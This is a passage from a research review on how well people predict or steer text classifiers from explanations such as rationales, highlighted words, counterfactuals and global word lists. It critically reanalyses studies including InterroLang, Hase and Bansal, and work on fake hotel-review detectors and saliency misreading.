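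The pooled counts compare individual explanations rather than types of explanation. People guessed the model's label correctly after 100 of the 108 explanations marked helpful (93 percent) and 56 of the 66 others (85 percent). The 8-point gap is in the hoped-for direction, but with so few cases it could easily be due to chance. For similar examples and for counterfactuals, guesses were slightly more accurate after explanations marked unhelpful, although changing a single guess could reverse either result.

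This design would likely produce a weak relationship between helpfulness ratings and correct guesses even if people were excellent judges of explanations. Someone who reads a useless counterfactual and then a clear rationale will mark only the rationale helpful and still guess correctly, so the counterfactual counts as an unhelpful explanation with a correct guess. Testing whether people can tell which explanations help them would require collecting a prediction after each explanation, before showing the next one.

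Feldhus and colleagues write that some explanations "induced false trust" and led users to predict a different output from the model's. In the reconstruction, the evidence for this is eight explanations that participants marked helpful before guessing wrong. None of the eight was a rationale, and several may belong to the same guess. False trust is a plausible account of these cases, but a participant may instead have found one explanation mildly useful and guessed wrong because of another, or because of their own reading of the text.

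### Word attributions did much better than before

The two studies differ mostly in how helpful people found highlighted words. Raters in the first study found 42 percent of attributions for single inputs helpful, while participants in this one found 83 percent of word attributions helpful, the highest share of any type. The other four types that appear in both studies ranked in the same order, from most to least helpful: rationales, similar examples, adversarial examples, and counterfactuals.

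The most likely reason is that participants now had a different use for them. Someone who already knows that the model called a tweet offensive, and wants to know why, may get little from a list of words. If the label is hidden, the same list can nearly give it away. Feldhus and colleagues illustrate word attributions with a tweet in which "fat", "ugly" and "liar" matter most, and anyone who sees these words at the top would guess "offensive". This makes attributions useful for guessing without making them any better as accounts of how the model works. (It would help less with the yes/no questions, where "disco" and "##nu" point to neither answer.)

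Participants also saw the attributions alongside other explanations. Feldhus and colleagues suggest that people use attributions and rationales to form a hypothesis about the model, and counterfactuals and adversarial examples to check it. Participants' judgments of helpfulness fit the suggestion about forming a hypothesis better than the one about checking it, since they found adversarial examples helpful only slightly more than half the time and counterfactuals much less often.

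The four authors probably affected the result as well, because they had built the tool and knew that "##nu" was a piece of a word and how far to trust the scores. But if they had simply liked their own tool, the marks for counterfactuals should have gone up too, and these stayed at about a quarter. Sentence attributions come from the same scores but reached only 60 percent, perhaps because the reader still has to work out which part of a highlighted sentence mattered.

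The best explanation type depends on the measure. In the paper, Feldhus and colleagues conclude that rationales assist users most, which fits the accuracy column. In their conference slides, they rank feature attribution first and rationales second, which fits the helpfulness column. The data don't show which of these two is better overall, but both did better than counterfactuals on both measures.

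### What participants could have known without understanding the model

Nobody guessed labels without explanations, so the simulatability gain can't be calculated. The models' accuracy gives a rough baseline instead. A person who ignored the explanations and always gave the right answer would match the three models about three quarters of the time. The participants made five or six wrong guesses out of 54, so they matched the models about 90 percent of the time. They probably learned something about the models' labels from the dialogues that a good reader of the texts wouldn't have known, though some of their advantage could have come from the authors' experience with these models.

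Some of it could also have come from participants copying the label from explanations that printed it. Feldhus and colleagues describe the task as guessing a label that is not shown, but their written instructions include no step for hiding it in the replies. In their sample conversation, the adversarial example and the counterfactual both print an original prediction.

The results suggest that adversarial examples did not regularly give away the model's label. If they had, participants would have had no reason to mark 11 of 25 unhelpful, and this type of explanation would hardly have had the lowest accuracy. But participants may have seen labels, some of which were wrong. In the sample conversation, the two replies disagree about the model's original prediction, and InterroLang lists this input among the model's mistakes. The right answer to whether an interstate runs from coast to coast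 is presumably yes. If so, the model must have predicted no, and a participant who copied "True" from the adversarial example would have guessed wrong.

*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), a later forward simulation study, avoids the problem by withholding the AI's classification during the test, so participants have to infer it from the explanation. This precaution would not be enough for InterroLang's rationales, because the language model Dolly wrote them to support the predicted label. A rationale about insults to someone's body reveals the label "offensive" without using the word. Participants guessed correctly after all 26 rationales they marked helpful, but they would have done so even if the rationales had been completely wrong about the classifier's reasons, as long as the arguments were clear. Their correct guesses show that people can usually recognise which label a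 text supports. Participants would have had to predict the label for a different input to show whether the rationales also taught them something about the classifier.

### Did dialogues beat single explanations?

Feldhus and colleagues did not compare explanation dialogues with one-off explanations. Every participant could open up to six explanations, and no group had to guess after one. Yet they write in the abstract that users could predict the model more reliably from a dialogue than from one-off explanations, and they go further in their slides, where they call multi-turn explanations necessary.

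The evidence for the claim is that participants seldom guessed after a single explanation. In the reconstruction, they marked about 3.2 explanations per input. The averages in the table are higher because a long conversation counts once under every explanation type it contains. But this shows when people felt ready to guess, which may have been later than necessary. Opening another explanation took little time, and participants were invited in the instructions to continue if they were not comfortable deciding.

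The random order alone could also have produced conversations of this length. A participant who trusted only rationales would open explanations until one came up. Because the rationale is equally likely to be in any of the six positions, this person would open 3.5 explanations on average and would guess after one explanation for only a sixth of the inputs. A researcher looking at the number of turns might conclude that this person needed to combine explanations, even though the rationale alone would have been enough every time.

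There is some evidence against this picture, since participants marked about two explanations per input as helpful and so felt they were using more than one. It is unknown whether the extra explanation changed any guesses. Breaking down accuracy by the number of turns would not have answered this, because people stop early on easy inputs and keep reading on hard ones. Long conversations could therefore have lower accuracy even if every additional explanation helped. A fair test would randomly assign people to see one explanation or several for the same inputs.

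These conversations can also only loosely be called dialogues. The shuffled list determined what participants asked next, so they could not follow up on a confusing reply, which is supposed to be the main advantage of a conversation over a fixed display. Feldhus (2024) later made a related criticism of conversational explanation systems, including InterroLang, saying that they do not take context into account and often resemble question answering, where the user requests an explanation and the system provides it.

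Other researchers have run better comparisons, but mostly with models that make predictions from tables of facts. *SimXAI* (2026) improved the chat component of TalkToModel, the system that InterroLang adapts, and found over 30 sessions that users answered more questions about explanations correctly. This suggests a good chat system is better than a poor one, but it does not compare chat with a single explanation. A study by Baniecki and others, summarised in *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-based XAI Systems* (Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues, 2024), comes closer to that comparison. Domain specialists understood a model's incorrect predictions better after several explanations in a fixed order than after one. However, they had to judge whether the model was right, rather than predict its output.

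*Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues, 2026) tested whether being able to discuss explanations with a chatbot helps people. Forty-two people worked with a model that predicts bike rentals and saw plots of how each factor affected its predictions. One group could also question a chatbot about the plots, while the other had a page of written questions and answers. Later, without this help, the chatbot group answered 50 percent of the questions about the model's behaviour correctly, against 47 percent for the other group. The groups were about equally good at spotting where the model goes wrong. These results are preliminary, and participants did not use either kind of help very much, so the study may not have been a fair test of the chatbot.

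Mindlin and colleagues did find an advantage for conversation. Their participants predicted whether a model would classify a person as earning more than $50,000 a year. They first made predictions without explanations, which gave the baseline that InterroLang's study lacked. They then learned about the model either from a chat window, where they chose from prepared questions, or from a static report with all the answers. The two groups started out about equal, but the chat group predicted the model better in a final test without explanations (p = 0.004). The analysis covers only 107 of the 200 people recruited, mainly because many failed checks for attention or completion. This could distort the comparison if the two formats led different kinds of people to quit or stop paying attention.

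People who read the report had every explanation but did worse than those who picked their own. Even taken at face value, this result does not support the idea that people need more explanations. Choosing a question may make people think harder about what they want to know, or it may stop them from skimming. Either would be a reason to let users choose, which InterroLang's simulation study did not do.

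Mindlin and colleagues also compared the questions asked by the 15 chat users who improved most with those asked by 15 who did not improve. The users who improved asked far more often what would happen if one attribute changed and everything else stayed the same. Yet both groups rated the answers to this question the least useful. The users who improved also asked more questions overall, so these answers may not be what helped them. Still, they gave their lowest rating to a type of explanation they had often asked for, which suggests that ratings don't reliably show which explanations work.

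## A controlled test in which ratings did not predict understanding

In InterroLang's second study, the explanation types that people found helpful were mostly the ones that went with correct guesses, but there were too few wrong guesses to be sure. In 2020, Hase and Bansal had run a stricter test, in which students predicted a model's outputs before and after seeing explanations and rated the explanations from 1 to 7. The ratings did not predict whether students would get an item right, but the experiment was small and could easily have missed a modest link.

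### Five methods, none of them a written reason

The students worked with two small neural networks. One labels single sentences from film reviews as positive or negative and is right 81 percent of the time. The other uses a person's record to predict whether they earn more than $50,000 a year and is right 83 percent of the time. Hase and Bansal explained the networks' predictions in five ways.

With LIME, the attribution method based on a simple linear model, students saw five words with their weights, a baseline and the total. For a review that begins "a cynical and serious look at teenage boys", the weights were 0.15 for "look", 0.10 for "best", −0.08 for "teenagers", −0.12 for "they" and −0.18 for "cynical", which add up to −0.13. The baseline, the linear model's output when none of the five words is present, was 0.54. The total was therefore 0.41, and the prediction was negative because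 the total was below 0.5.

Anchor searches for a rule that almost guarantees the prediction. For example, the rule might be that if a review contains "not" and "bad", the network will very probably classify it as positive, whatever the other words are. The rule applies only to inputs that meet its condition.

Prototype compares the input with known cases. The network turns each review into a list of numbers and measures its distance from 40 stored training examples per label (20 for the income records). The similarity to a stored example is

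similarity = e^(−distance²),

and the network predicts the label of the most similar one. Students saw that example and up to six words that contributed most to the similarity. Unlike the other methods, Prototype is part of the classifier, so students who used it were predicting a slightly different network from everyone else. The two were almost equally accurate on film reviews.

Decision Boundary is the closest of the five methods to a counterfactual explanation, and Hase and Bansal classify it as one in their slides. A program generates 10,000 edited versions of the input, keeps those that change the prediction, and picks the one with the fewest edits. Students saw the edits one at a time, with the gap between the positive and negative scores after each. Keeping only versions that change the prediction avoids the main fault of Polyjuice in InterroLang, which often failed to change it.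 But the program doesn't check whether a person would also judge the edited review differently, so some of its edits may be adversarial examples.

The Composite method showed all four together, with only the final set of edits from Decision Boundary.

This experiment did not include free-text rationales, so its results cannot confirm or undermine the high ratings that rationales received elsewhere. Hase studied rationales with different colleagues later in 2020, in the work on label leakage.

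### Predictions before and after

Hase and Bansal recruited 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics, and trained each student on their assigned method. They excluded two who failed a screening test and one who finished implausibly fast, which left 29. Ten of these took a second test with a new method and dataset, so there were 39 tests, with 2,166 responses.

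In the forward simulation test, students first studied 16 examples with the true labels and the model's predictions, then predicted the model's output on up to 32 new inputs without looking back at the examples. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the same new inputs again. They never saw an explanation of an input they had to predict.

In the counterfactual simulation test, participants saw an input, its true label, the model's prediction and an edited version of the input, and predicted the model's output for the edited version. They then repeated the task with an explanation of the original prediction. Both tests used equal numbers of correct and incorrect model outputs for each label.

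Practice may account for some of any improvement in the second round, because students had already thought about every item once and, in the forward test, had also studied the examples twice. No group repeated the test without explanations, so Hase and Bansal slightly overstate their case when they write that any improvement is attributable to the explanations. Practice probably didn't add much, though, since forward accuracy was slightly lower the second time for three of the five methods.

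The bigger weakness is the small number of people. The 39 tests were spread over ten combinations of method and dataset, so each combination had only about four students. Everyone who worked on the same dataset also got the same items. This makes the methods easier to compare, but it means that the forward results on text depend on at most 32 reviews.

### Two clear gains, neither on film reviews alone

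Before seeing explanations, students predicted 62.67 percent of outputs correctly for film reviews and 70.74 percent for income records. The table shows the change in accuracy after they saw explanations, in percentage points with 95 percent confidence intervals, and the mean rating. Each figure combines the forward and counterfactual tests.

| Method | Gain, film reviews | Rating, film reviews | Gain, income records | Rating, income records |
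|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +0.99 ± 9.58 | 4.78 | +11.25 ± 8.83 | 5.36 |
| Composite | +3.80 ± 11.09 | 4.47 | +0.33 ± 10.30 | 5.10 |
| Prototype | +3.68 ± 9.67 | 4.45 | +1.68 ± 10.07 | 4.20 |
| Anchor | +1.71 ± 9.43 | 3.86 | +5.01 ± 8.58 | 4.99 |
| Decision Boundary | −1.93 ± 13.25 | 3.85 | +5.27 ± 10.08 | 4.61 |

Only LIME on income records had an effect whose interval excludes zero (p = .014). On film reviews, Composite had the best result, but students still predicted the model correctly only 66.47 percent of the time. This is weak evidence against the methods because the intervals are so wide. Composite's true effect on film reviews could plausibly be anywhere from a 7-point loss to a 15-point gain.

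Hase and Bansal also split the same responses by type of test, combining the two datasets.

| Method | Forward simulation | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | +5.70 ± 9.05 | +5.25 ± 10.59 |
| Anchor | +0.86 ± 10.48 | +5.66 ± 7.91 |
| Prototype | −2.64 ± 9.59 | +9.53 ± 8.55 |
| Decision Boundary | −0.92 ± 11.87 | +2.48 ± 11.62 |
| Composite | −2.07 ± 8.51 | +7.36 ± 9.38 |

Here the only clear gain is for Prototype in counterfactual simulation (p = .032). Its effect in forward simulation is slightly negative. Hase and Bansal suggest that these explanations may help only when people can see them beside the input. This could be because students in the forward test had to remember what they had learned from 16 explained examples, which some said was hard. A later study, *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021), alternated between training and testing to reduce this problem.

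The two clear gains are themselves not very secure. Hase and Shen include a summary of the experiment in a 2021 review of 70 interpretability papers, which points out that there was no Bonferroni correction, a stricter threshold for studies that run many tests. The two tables contain 20 comparisons, so the corrected threshold would be .05 ÷ 20 = .0025, and neither result comes close. If no method worked and the comparisons were independent, two or more of the 20 would still fall below .05 about a quarter of the time. (They are not independent, because both tables use the same responses.)

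Later work gives some support for LIME's gain on income records. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (Chen, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) describes programs trained to predict the income model's output in place of the students. With 16 training examples, the programs scored 94 percent with LIME, 89 percent with Anchor and 82 percent with no explanation, the same order as the students' scores. Two differences weaken this evidence. The programs saw the explanation of the item they had to predict, and a LIME explanation nearly contains the answer. The programs also did only forward simulation, while the student scores that Chen and colleagues used for comparison include the counterfactual test.

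Their own experiment with people is better evidence. Eighty participants, 20 per group, predicted whether a model's output would rise if one feature of the input increased. Those who had LIME explanations were right 69 percent of the time, compared with 49 percent for those without explanations, which is no better than guessing. The question suits LIME because the sign of a weight shows whether a feature raises or lowers the output.

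This helps more with records than with reviews, which isn't surprising because every record has the same fields. A student who learns how the model treats education can use that on the next person. Most of the words in one review don't appear in the next, and a word like "funny" can count for or against a film depending on the words around it. Hase and Bansal suspect that individual words are the wrong unit for explaining text models.

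### What the ratings could and could not predict

Students gave the explanations high ratings overall, with higher ratings for income records than for film reviews. On film reviews, LIME got the highest rating but only the fourth-largest gain. On income records, Composite ranked second in ratings but last in gains. Perhaps students rated it highly because it contained a lot of information, although that also gave them more to work through.

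The rank correlation between ratings and gains across the five methods is 0.4 for film reviews and 0.3 for income records, well below the 0.83 in InterroLang. With five methods, a correlation of at least 0.4, positive or negative, would occur about half the time even if the two rankings were unrelated. The ratings are also imprecise. LIME's 4.78 on film reviews has an interval of ±1.47, so LIME may not have been the students' favourite.

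Hase and Bansal therefore didn't rely on the averages. They looked at individual items in the second round of the counterfactual test, where a student rated an explanation and then predicted the model's output on the edited input. If ratings are a good guide, students should be right more often after explanations they rated highly. A logistic regression estimates this relationship:

log(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) = *a* + *b* × rating,

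where *p* is the probability of a correct prediction. If *b* is zero, the rating carries no information about whether the student will be right.

For film reviews (640 data points), an increase in rating from 4 to 5 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points. For income records (515 data points), the range was −2.6 to +5.3. Because some students give high ratings to everything, Hase and Bansal also compared each rating with the student's own average. On film reviews, a rating one standard deviation above that average was associated with a change of between −3.9 and +12.2 percentage points.

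All three ranges include zero, and Hase and Bansal conclude that they found no evidence that ratings predict correctness. They add that this does not show there is no association. At the upper end of the ranges, accuracy would rise by 5.2 points for each extra point of rating, so an explanation rated 6 would go with about 15 points more accuracy than one rated 3, which is more than any gain in the tables. The data are therefore compatible with ratings being either useless or a fairly good guide to correctness.

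The regression also leaves out what each student had predicted before seeing the explanation. A student who already had the right answer will probably still be right, whether they rate the explanation 7 or 2. Comparing ratings with the change in each student's answers would have tested more directly whether people recognise the explanations that help them.

The two tasks also used different inputs. Students rated how well an explanation accounted for the model's output on the original input, but they predicted its output on an edited one. An explanation can therefore deserve a high rating without helping students predict the output on the edited input.

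### Two film reviews

Explanations seemed to help people predict the model on the review "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two". The model labelled this review positive, and still did so after an edit that replaced "sucks" with "bothers" but kept "funny moment".

LIME made the model's odd judgement understandable. The weights for "funny" and "moment", together with the baseline, came to 1.04, and "sucks" subtracted only 0.23. A student could see that the positive words were unchanged and that "bothers" was a similar complaint to "sucks", so the label would probably stay the same. Prototype showed another lukewarm review, "Murders by Numbers isn't a great movie, but it's a perfectly acceptable widget", and marked "but" and "funny" as important. The edited review also followed a complaint with a concession.

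Among the students who used these two methods, three of six were right before the explanations and five of six afterwards. The item illustrates how an explanation can help, but two more correct answers are too few to prove that it did.

The other item began with "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events", which the model labelled positive. The edited version was "A teary film, simple in form but vibrant with devoid events", which it labelled negative. After reading explanations, only 7 of 13 students predicted the change, and no method raised accuracy.

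Anchor's rule was the single word "bittersweet", meaning that a review containing it will very probably be labeled positive. The edit removed the word, and the rule doesn't cover reviews without it. A student could easily misread the rule to mean that a positive label required "bittersweet", and would then have made the right prediction by luck.

LIME's explanation was misleading. It reported a baseline of 0.91 and gave five words weights smaller than 0.04. Three of the five were the words that the edit replaced, but the numbers implied that the review would stay strongly positive even if all five were removed. A student who understood them would have predicted the wrong label. The student might still have given the explanation a decent rating, since nothing on the screen showed that LIME's linear model had failed to capture what the network was doing.

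Decision Boundary showed students "A sappy film, simple in link but unique with human events", which the model classified as negative. This showed that changing three words could turn the label from positive to negative, but students could not tell whether "sappy" had caused the change, or whether the model would treat "teary" the same way. Prototype showed a favourable review of a different film and marked no words as important, so students could not tell what the two reviews had in common.

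In each case the students had no way to infer the model's prediction for the edited sentence from the explanation of the original. Hase and Bansal argue that better explanations would distinguish factors that are sufficient for a prediction from those that are necessary, and would point out which similarities between two inputs matter to the model. For example, "bittersweet" may have been sufficient for a positive label, but to predict the effect of removing it, students needed to know whether it was necessary.

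The edits made the task harder. A program had replaced up to five words per sentence with words that have similar embeddings, producing phrases like "devoid events" that no critic would write. Hase and Bansal defend such inputs by saying that a model will still produce some output for them, and that they wanted to test all of its possible behaviour. That is reasonable for a test of the model, but people who want to understand a review classifier mostly care about reviews that someone might write. Explanations could be more useful for those than the results on film reviews suggest.

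### Larger tests of the same question

Later experiments with other kinds of data have also found at most a weak link between ratings and performance. In *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), people learned from an AI agent how to get the most out of Social Security, the US pension system, then took a test. Satisfaction correlated only weakly with test scores, and people said they were satisfied with "placebic" explanations, which have the form of an explanation but no useful content. But the test measured what people had learned about Social Security, not whether they could predict the agent.

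*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* is closer to Hase and Bansal's design. Its 200 participants saw curves with a highlighted section and predicted whether a simulated AI would put each curve in class A or class B. The AI's decision depended on whether a particular stretch of the curve contained a peak or a valley. The researchers had written this rule themselves, so they could control how correct the explanations were, which is impossible with a real network. They highlighted exactly the right stretch for one group and shifted the highlight for the others, so that only 85, 70 or 55 percent of it was in the right place.

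After 20 practice rounds with feedback, the group with fully correct highlights predicted 69 percent of the AI's decisions. The other three groups predicted 63, 54 and 53 percent, and guessing would give 50. Participants also rated the explanations on five scales, including how helpful and satisfying they were. No scale had a correlation with accuracy above 0.24 when averaged over the four groups.

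The correlation was 0.28 to 0.43 in the group with fully correct highlights and mostly close to zero in the others. Each group had only about 50 people, so a true correlation of zero can easily be measured as 0.2 or more. Still, the pattern would help explain the earlier result. The students in 2020 were rating explanations of unknown correctness, and at least one explanation, LIME's account of the "bittersweet" review, was badly wrong about the model.

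People also had trouble noticing when they had not understood. Of those shown the least correct highlights, 37 percent agreed that they understood how the AI worked, although the group's predictions were barely better than chance. Predicting well did not guarantee understanding. Only 12 of the 23 people who saw fully correct highlights and got at least 16 of the 20 test items right could describe the pattern the AI used. Some of the other 11 may have understood it but struggled to put the shape of a curve into words.

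## How people read highlighted words, and whether highlights help them steer a model

Highlighted words gave mixed results in the earlier experiments. InterroLang's raters found only 42 percent of attributions for single inputs helpful, and LIME clearly helped Hase and Bansal's students predict the model on income records but not on film reviews. Researchers have tested two possible reasons on people. Highlights on one text may reveal little about how the model treats the next, and readers may see a word as more or less important than its colour is meant to show.

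### Learning to fool a detector of fake hotel reviews

In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues had 173 online workers study programs that label hotel reviews as genuine or fake. People get only about 60 percent of these reviews right, while the programs get 88 to 90 percent. The task is suitable for testing whether people can predict a program's labels, because participants who judged the reviews themselves would match those labels only about 58 percent of the time.

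One program is a logistic regression, which adds up a fixed weight for each word. The other is a version of BERT, in which a word's effect depends on the words around it.

Each participant worked through 20 training reviews and 10 test reviews. They first guessed the program's label. Then they saw its prediction and had up to three minutes to edit the review so that the program became less confident, with the prediction and confidence updating as they typed. They could make changes such as turning "My husband and I" into "We", but they could not change what the reviewer had experienced at the hotel, for example by inventing unfriendly staff.

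During training, most groups also saw highlights after guessing. The test reviews had no highlights, so any benefit there had to come from what participants had learned. For BERT, the highlights came from LIME, Integrated Gradients or a linear "student" model. Arora and colleagues trained the student to copy BERT's labels on about 13,700 other hotel reviews, and it agreed with BERT on 88 percent of them. One more group saw the student's highlights plus a list of the 20 words it most strongly associated with each label.

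Each group had about 25 people. The table shows the percentage of correct guesses, the percentage of predictions that participants flipped, and the average drop in confidence in percentage points.

| Model and explanation | Correct guesses | Flipped, training | Flipped, test | Confidence drop, training | Confidence drop, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, none | 53.1 | 8.2 | 15.0 | 8.0 | 5.9 |
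| Logistic regression, its own weights | 54.5 | 36.7 | 16.0 | 21.3 | 8.9 |
| BERT, none | 57.1 | 15.0 | 12.4 | 10.7 | 9.2 |
| BERT, LIME | 56.4 | 14.4 | 7.7 | 10.2 | 6.1 |
| BERT, Integrated Gradients | 56.6 | 23.6 | 13.6 | 16.5 | 10.4 |
| BERT, student's weights | 60.5 | 32.2 | 21.3 | 22.6 | 14.9 |
| BERT, student's weights and word list | 55.7 | 40.6 | 31.6 | 29.9 | 23.6 |

No explanation clearly improved participants' guesses, not even the exact weights of the logistic regression. The measure is a little harsh because it includes guesses participants made before they had seen many explanations.

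The groups differed much more clearly in editing. At test, people who had seen the word list lowered BERT's confidence by 14.3 points more than the group without explanations (95 percent interval 8.7 to 19.9). The estimated advantage for the student's highlights alone was 5.0 points, but the interval (−0.7 to 10.7) includes zero. LIME and Integrated Gradients did not help at test, although Integrated Gradients had helped while the highlights were on screen.

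Arora and colleagues describe the logistic regression's 3-point advantage at test as significant at the 5 percent level, but their reported interval of −0.2 to 6.0 includes zero, so the result is weaker than the paper suggests. The effect of the word list is about five standard errors from zero and would still be clearly significant after a correction for the number of comparisons.

### Why people could steer a model they could not predict

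To guess a label, a participant has to know how all the evidence in a review adds up. To lower the model's confidence, it can be enough to know the effect of one word. This is easiest to see in a simplified logistic regression:

score = starting value + weight of word 1 + weight of word 2 + …

The model predicts "fake" if the score is above zero. Qu, Guo and Wang trained such a model on the same hotel reviews in *Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?* (2025). "Chicago", "luxury" and "vacation" pointed to fake reviews, while "bathroom" and "street" pointed to genuine ones.

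Suppose a review contains "Chicago" (0.6), "luxury" (0.4), "bathroom" (−0.5) and "street" (−0.7). These weights are made up, and the score starts at zero. The total is −0.2, so the model predicts "genuine". A participant who remembers only the words that point to fake reviews would wrongly guess "fake". But after seeing the prediction, the same participant could add "vacation" (0.5) to the review, which raises the score to 0.3 and changes the prediction to "fake".

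Editing therefore reveals partial knowledge that a right-or-wrong guess can miss. Participants could also succeed by trial and error, because they could still watch the confidence change during the test. The group without explanations flipped 12 percent of BERT's test predictions this way.

The group with the word list was the best at steering BERT but guessed its labels no better than the group without explanations (55.7 percent against 57.1 percent). A list like this could help an engineer look for weaknesses, or help a dishonest hotel owner get past the detector, but it would be much less useful for predicting how the detector will label the next review.

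### A list of words against highlights on single reviews

LIME and Integrated Gradients are local attributions, which explain the prediction for one input. The same word can get a high score in one review and a low score in another, so participants had to work out a general pattern from 20 separate reviews. The student's weights are global. They describe the model's behaviour across all reviews, so what participants learned about "Chicago" in one review also applied to the next. The student only approximates BERT, but it was apparently close enough for this purpose.

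The list also included words that were not in the review on screen, which people could add. Highlights can only help them decide what to delete or replace.

Participants who saw the student's weights only as highlights lowered BERT's confidence by 14.9 points at test, while those who also had the list lowered it by 23.6 points, which suggests that the list itself was the main advantage. The logistic regression's weights are also global, and they describe that model exactly. Showing them as highlights raised the share of predictions that participants flipped from 8 to 37 percent in training, but the difference at test was only one percentage point. Participants seem to have followed the highlights while they could see them and remembered little afterwards.

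No group got the list without highlights, or a list that combined LIME scores from many reviews, so it is hard to say how much of the benefit came from the student model and how much from having any short summary to memorise. At test, only about 18 percent of insertions contained words from the list. Either those few edits were very effective, or participants had learned something broader from the list, for example that place names matter.

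Participants who saw poor highlights still relied on them. The LIME group made 67 percent of their first substitutions in the most strongly highlighted fifth of the words, compared with 51 percent for Integrated Gradients and 47 percent for the student's weights. But editing the words LIME highlighted lowered BERT's confidence less than editing the words the other two methods highlighted.

A word's weight also doesn't explain why the word matters. Qu and colleagues showed eight people hotel reviews with the logistic regression's predictions and its most predictive words highlighted. All eight were confused, and some invented reasons that had nothing to do with the model. They found it easier to reason about the predictions when each highlighted word came with a written pattern, for example, that fake reviews often use prominent place or brand names.

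Language models had proposed these patterns after seeing the list of predictive words. The patterns also helped a classifier trained on Chicago reviews label reviews from three other cities, raising its accuracy from 74 percent with words alone to 78 percent with words and patterns. In an earlier study by the same researchers with 220 participants, people who saw the patterns were better at spotting fake reviews on their own than people who saw only the words. This is good evidence that the participants learned something about fake reviews from the patterns, but neither study asked people to predict or steer the classifier.

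### The same colour can look more or less important

People can misread even a perfectly accurate score. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, tested this by showing people sentences with words shaded in red and asking how important a particular word had been to the model, from 1 to 7. In their main study, 50 people each rated one word in each of 150 short English reviews. The shades were random, so long words were no more likely than short ones to be dark. If people judged only by colour, a word's length should not affect its rating.

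Colour had by far the largest effect on ratings. Its F statistic, which shows how clearly a factor stands out from the noise, was 729, against 4.2 for word length. The effect of length was still significant, with ratings rising up to about eight letters and then falling. People also gave higher ratings to strongly positive or negative words, to words in shorter sentences and to words they saw later in the session. A word's rating also depended on how its shade compared with the others in the sentence, so the same red could get a higher rating in one sentence than in another.

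A second study, with 25 German speakers and a supposed fact-checking model, again found effects of word length, sentence length and time. It also shows more clearly how large such distortions can be. One step of the seven-point rating averages about 1.7 units on the statistical model's scale. Writing a word entirely in capitals added 1.9 units, or roughly one step, but with a standard error of almost 1 unit. A capital first letter added 0.4 units, about a quarter of a step. Time expressions such as "today" were rated about one step higher than punctuation marks of the same colour.

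Some of these ratings may reflect disbelief rather than misreading. One participant gave a red full stop only a 3 because they could not see why it would matter. They may have seen the colour correctly but not believed it, which was reasonable given that the colours were random. Disbelief may also explain some of the higher ratings for emotional words, since participants thought the model was judging sentiment.

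The effect of word length seems more like a visual one, because a long word gets a larger patch of colour. Schuff and colleagues tested this in a third study, in which 60 people saw real Integrated Gradients scores in three formats: ordinary shading, bars of equal width above the words, and corrected shading. The effect reappeared with ordinary shading and disappeared with the bars.

The corrected shading worked less well. A program used the results of the first study to predict which words people would overrate or underrate, then lightened or darkened them to compensate. On three example sentences, it was supposed to remove 84 to 100 percent of the predicted bias. With real readers, it removed the drift in ratings over the session but replaced the word-length bias with a different one. Neither format removed most of the other distortions. Bars seem safer because they leave the scores unchanged,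 while the correction shows people a different colour from the one the attribution method produced.

A word's neighbours also affect how important it seems. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues, 2023) repeated the test with 100 people and sentences from Wikipedia, and again found effects of word length and time. With random scores, a strongly coloured "New" could make "York" seem more important, because readers treat the two words as a unit. When two words did not belong together, a strongly coloured neighbour made a word seem less important. The pattern differed with real attribution scores, but neighbours still influenced the ratings.

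This is an argument for scoring phrases or sentences instead of single words, and Hong and Roth found that sentence attributions helped predictor models more than word attributions did. But misreading probably isn't the main reason highlights fail simulation tests. Most of these distortions are small compared with the effect of colour, and the studies did not measure whether they worsen predictions. The editing results suggest a larger problem, which is that even people who use highlights successfully on one review may learn little that applies to others.

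### Do these findings still hold for large language models?

Schuff's findings on misread highlights probably still hold for more capable models, because they depend on the reader and the display. Most of the ratings were of random colours that no model had produced, so a more capable model would not have changed them.

Recent ratings of highlights are no better than older ones. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026) asked 166 people to compare word highlights with ChatGPT's written reasons why product reviews were fake or genuine. On a scale from −2 (highlights much better) to +2 (written reasons much better), the averages ranged from 0.83 for mental effort to 1.33 for satisfaction. Some participants liked highlights for their speed, but many found them arbitrary.

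The study's design favoured the written reasons, though. The highlights came from a separate classifier, while ChatGPT labelled the reviews and explained its own labels. ChatGPT was instructed to give a "convincing, trustworthy" explanation based on the signs of fakery that ten interviewees had said they look for. Such reasons are designed to sound plausible, whether or not they describe how either classifier works. The ratings for satisfaction and understandability were also almost perfectly correlated (0.99), so the six scales provide much less evidence than six independent measures would.

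Familiar signs of a fake review can also be wrong. Qu and colleagues asked Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model from 2025, to label the hotel reviews, and it got 67 percent right. Its accuracy fell to 60 percent when it first wrote down patterns from its general knowledge and used those. It was 70 percent when the patterns were based on the logistic regression's predictive words. An explanation that matches what people believe about fake reviews could therefore get excellent ratings but miss the cues a trained detector uses.

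Highlights can also make people too trusting of a language model's answers. In *HoT* (2025), a language model marked the facts it used in its reasoning, and 63 students checked whether its answers were right. The highlights made them about 15 seconds faster but more inclined to accept an answer. Because the model made the highlights itself and they weren't based on attribution scores, the study shows how people react to highlights in general, not whether attributions are useful.

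It is less clear whether a global word list would help people steer a large language model. The method needs only the model's labels, so it could work when a language model does a narrow job such as filtering reviews. But a linear student model can copy another model only if individual words have fairly stable effects, and a chatbot that answers open questions has no fixed set of labels to copy. None of these recent studies asked people to use attributions to predict or steer a language model, so the best human evidence on steering still comes from experiments with BERT and a logistic regression.

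## Whether convincing explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 let people predict those models

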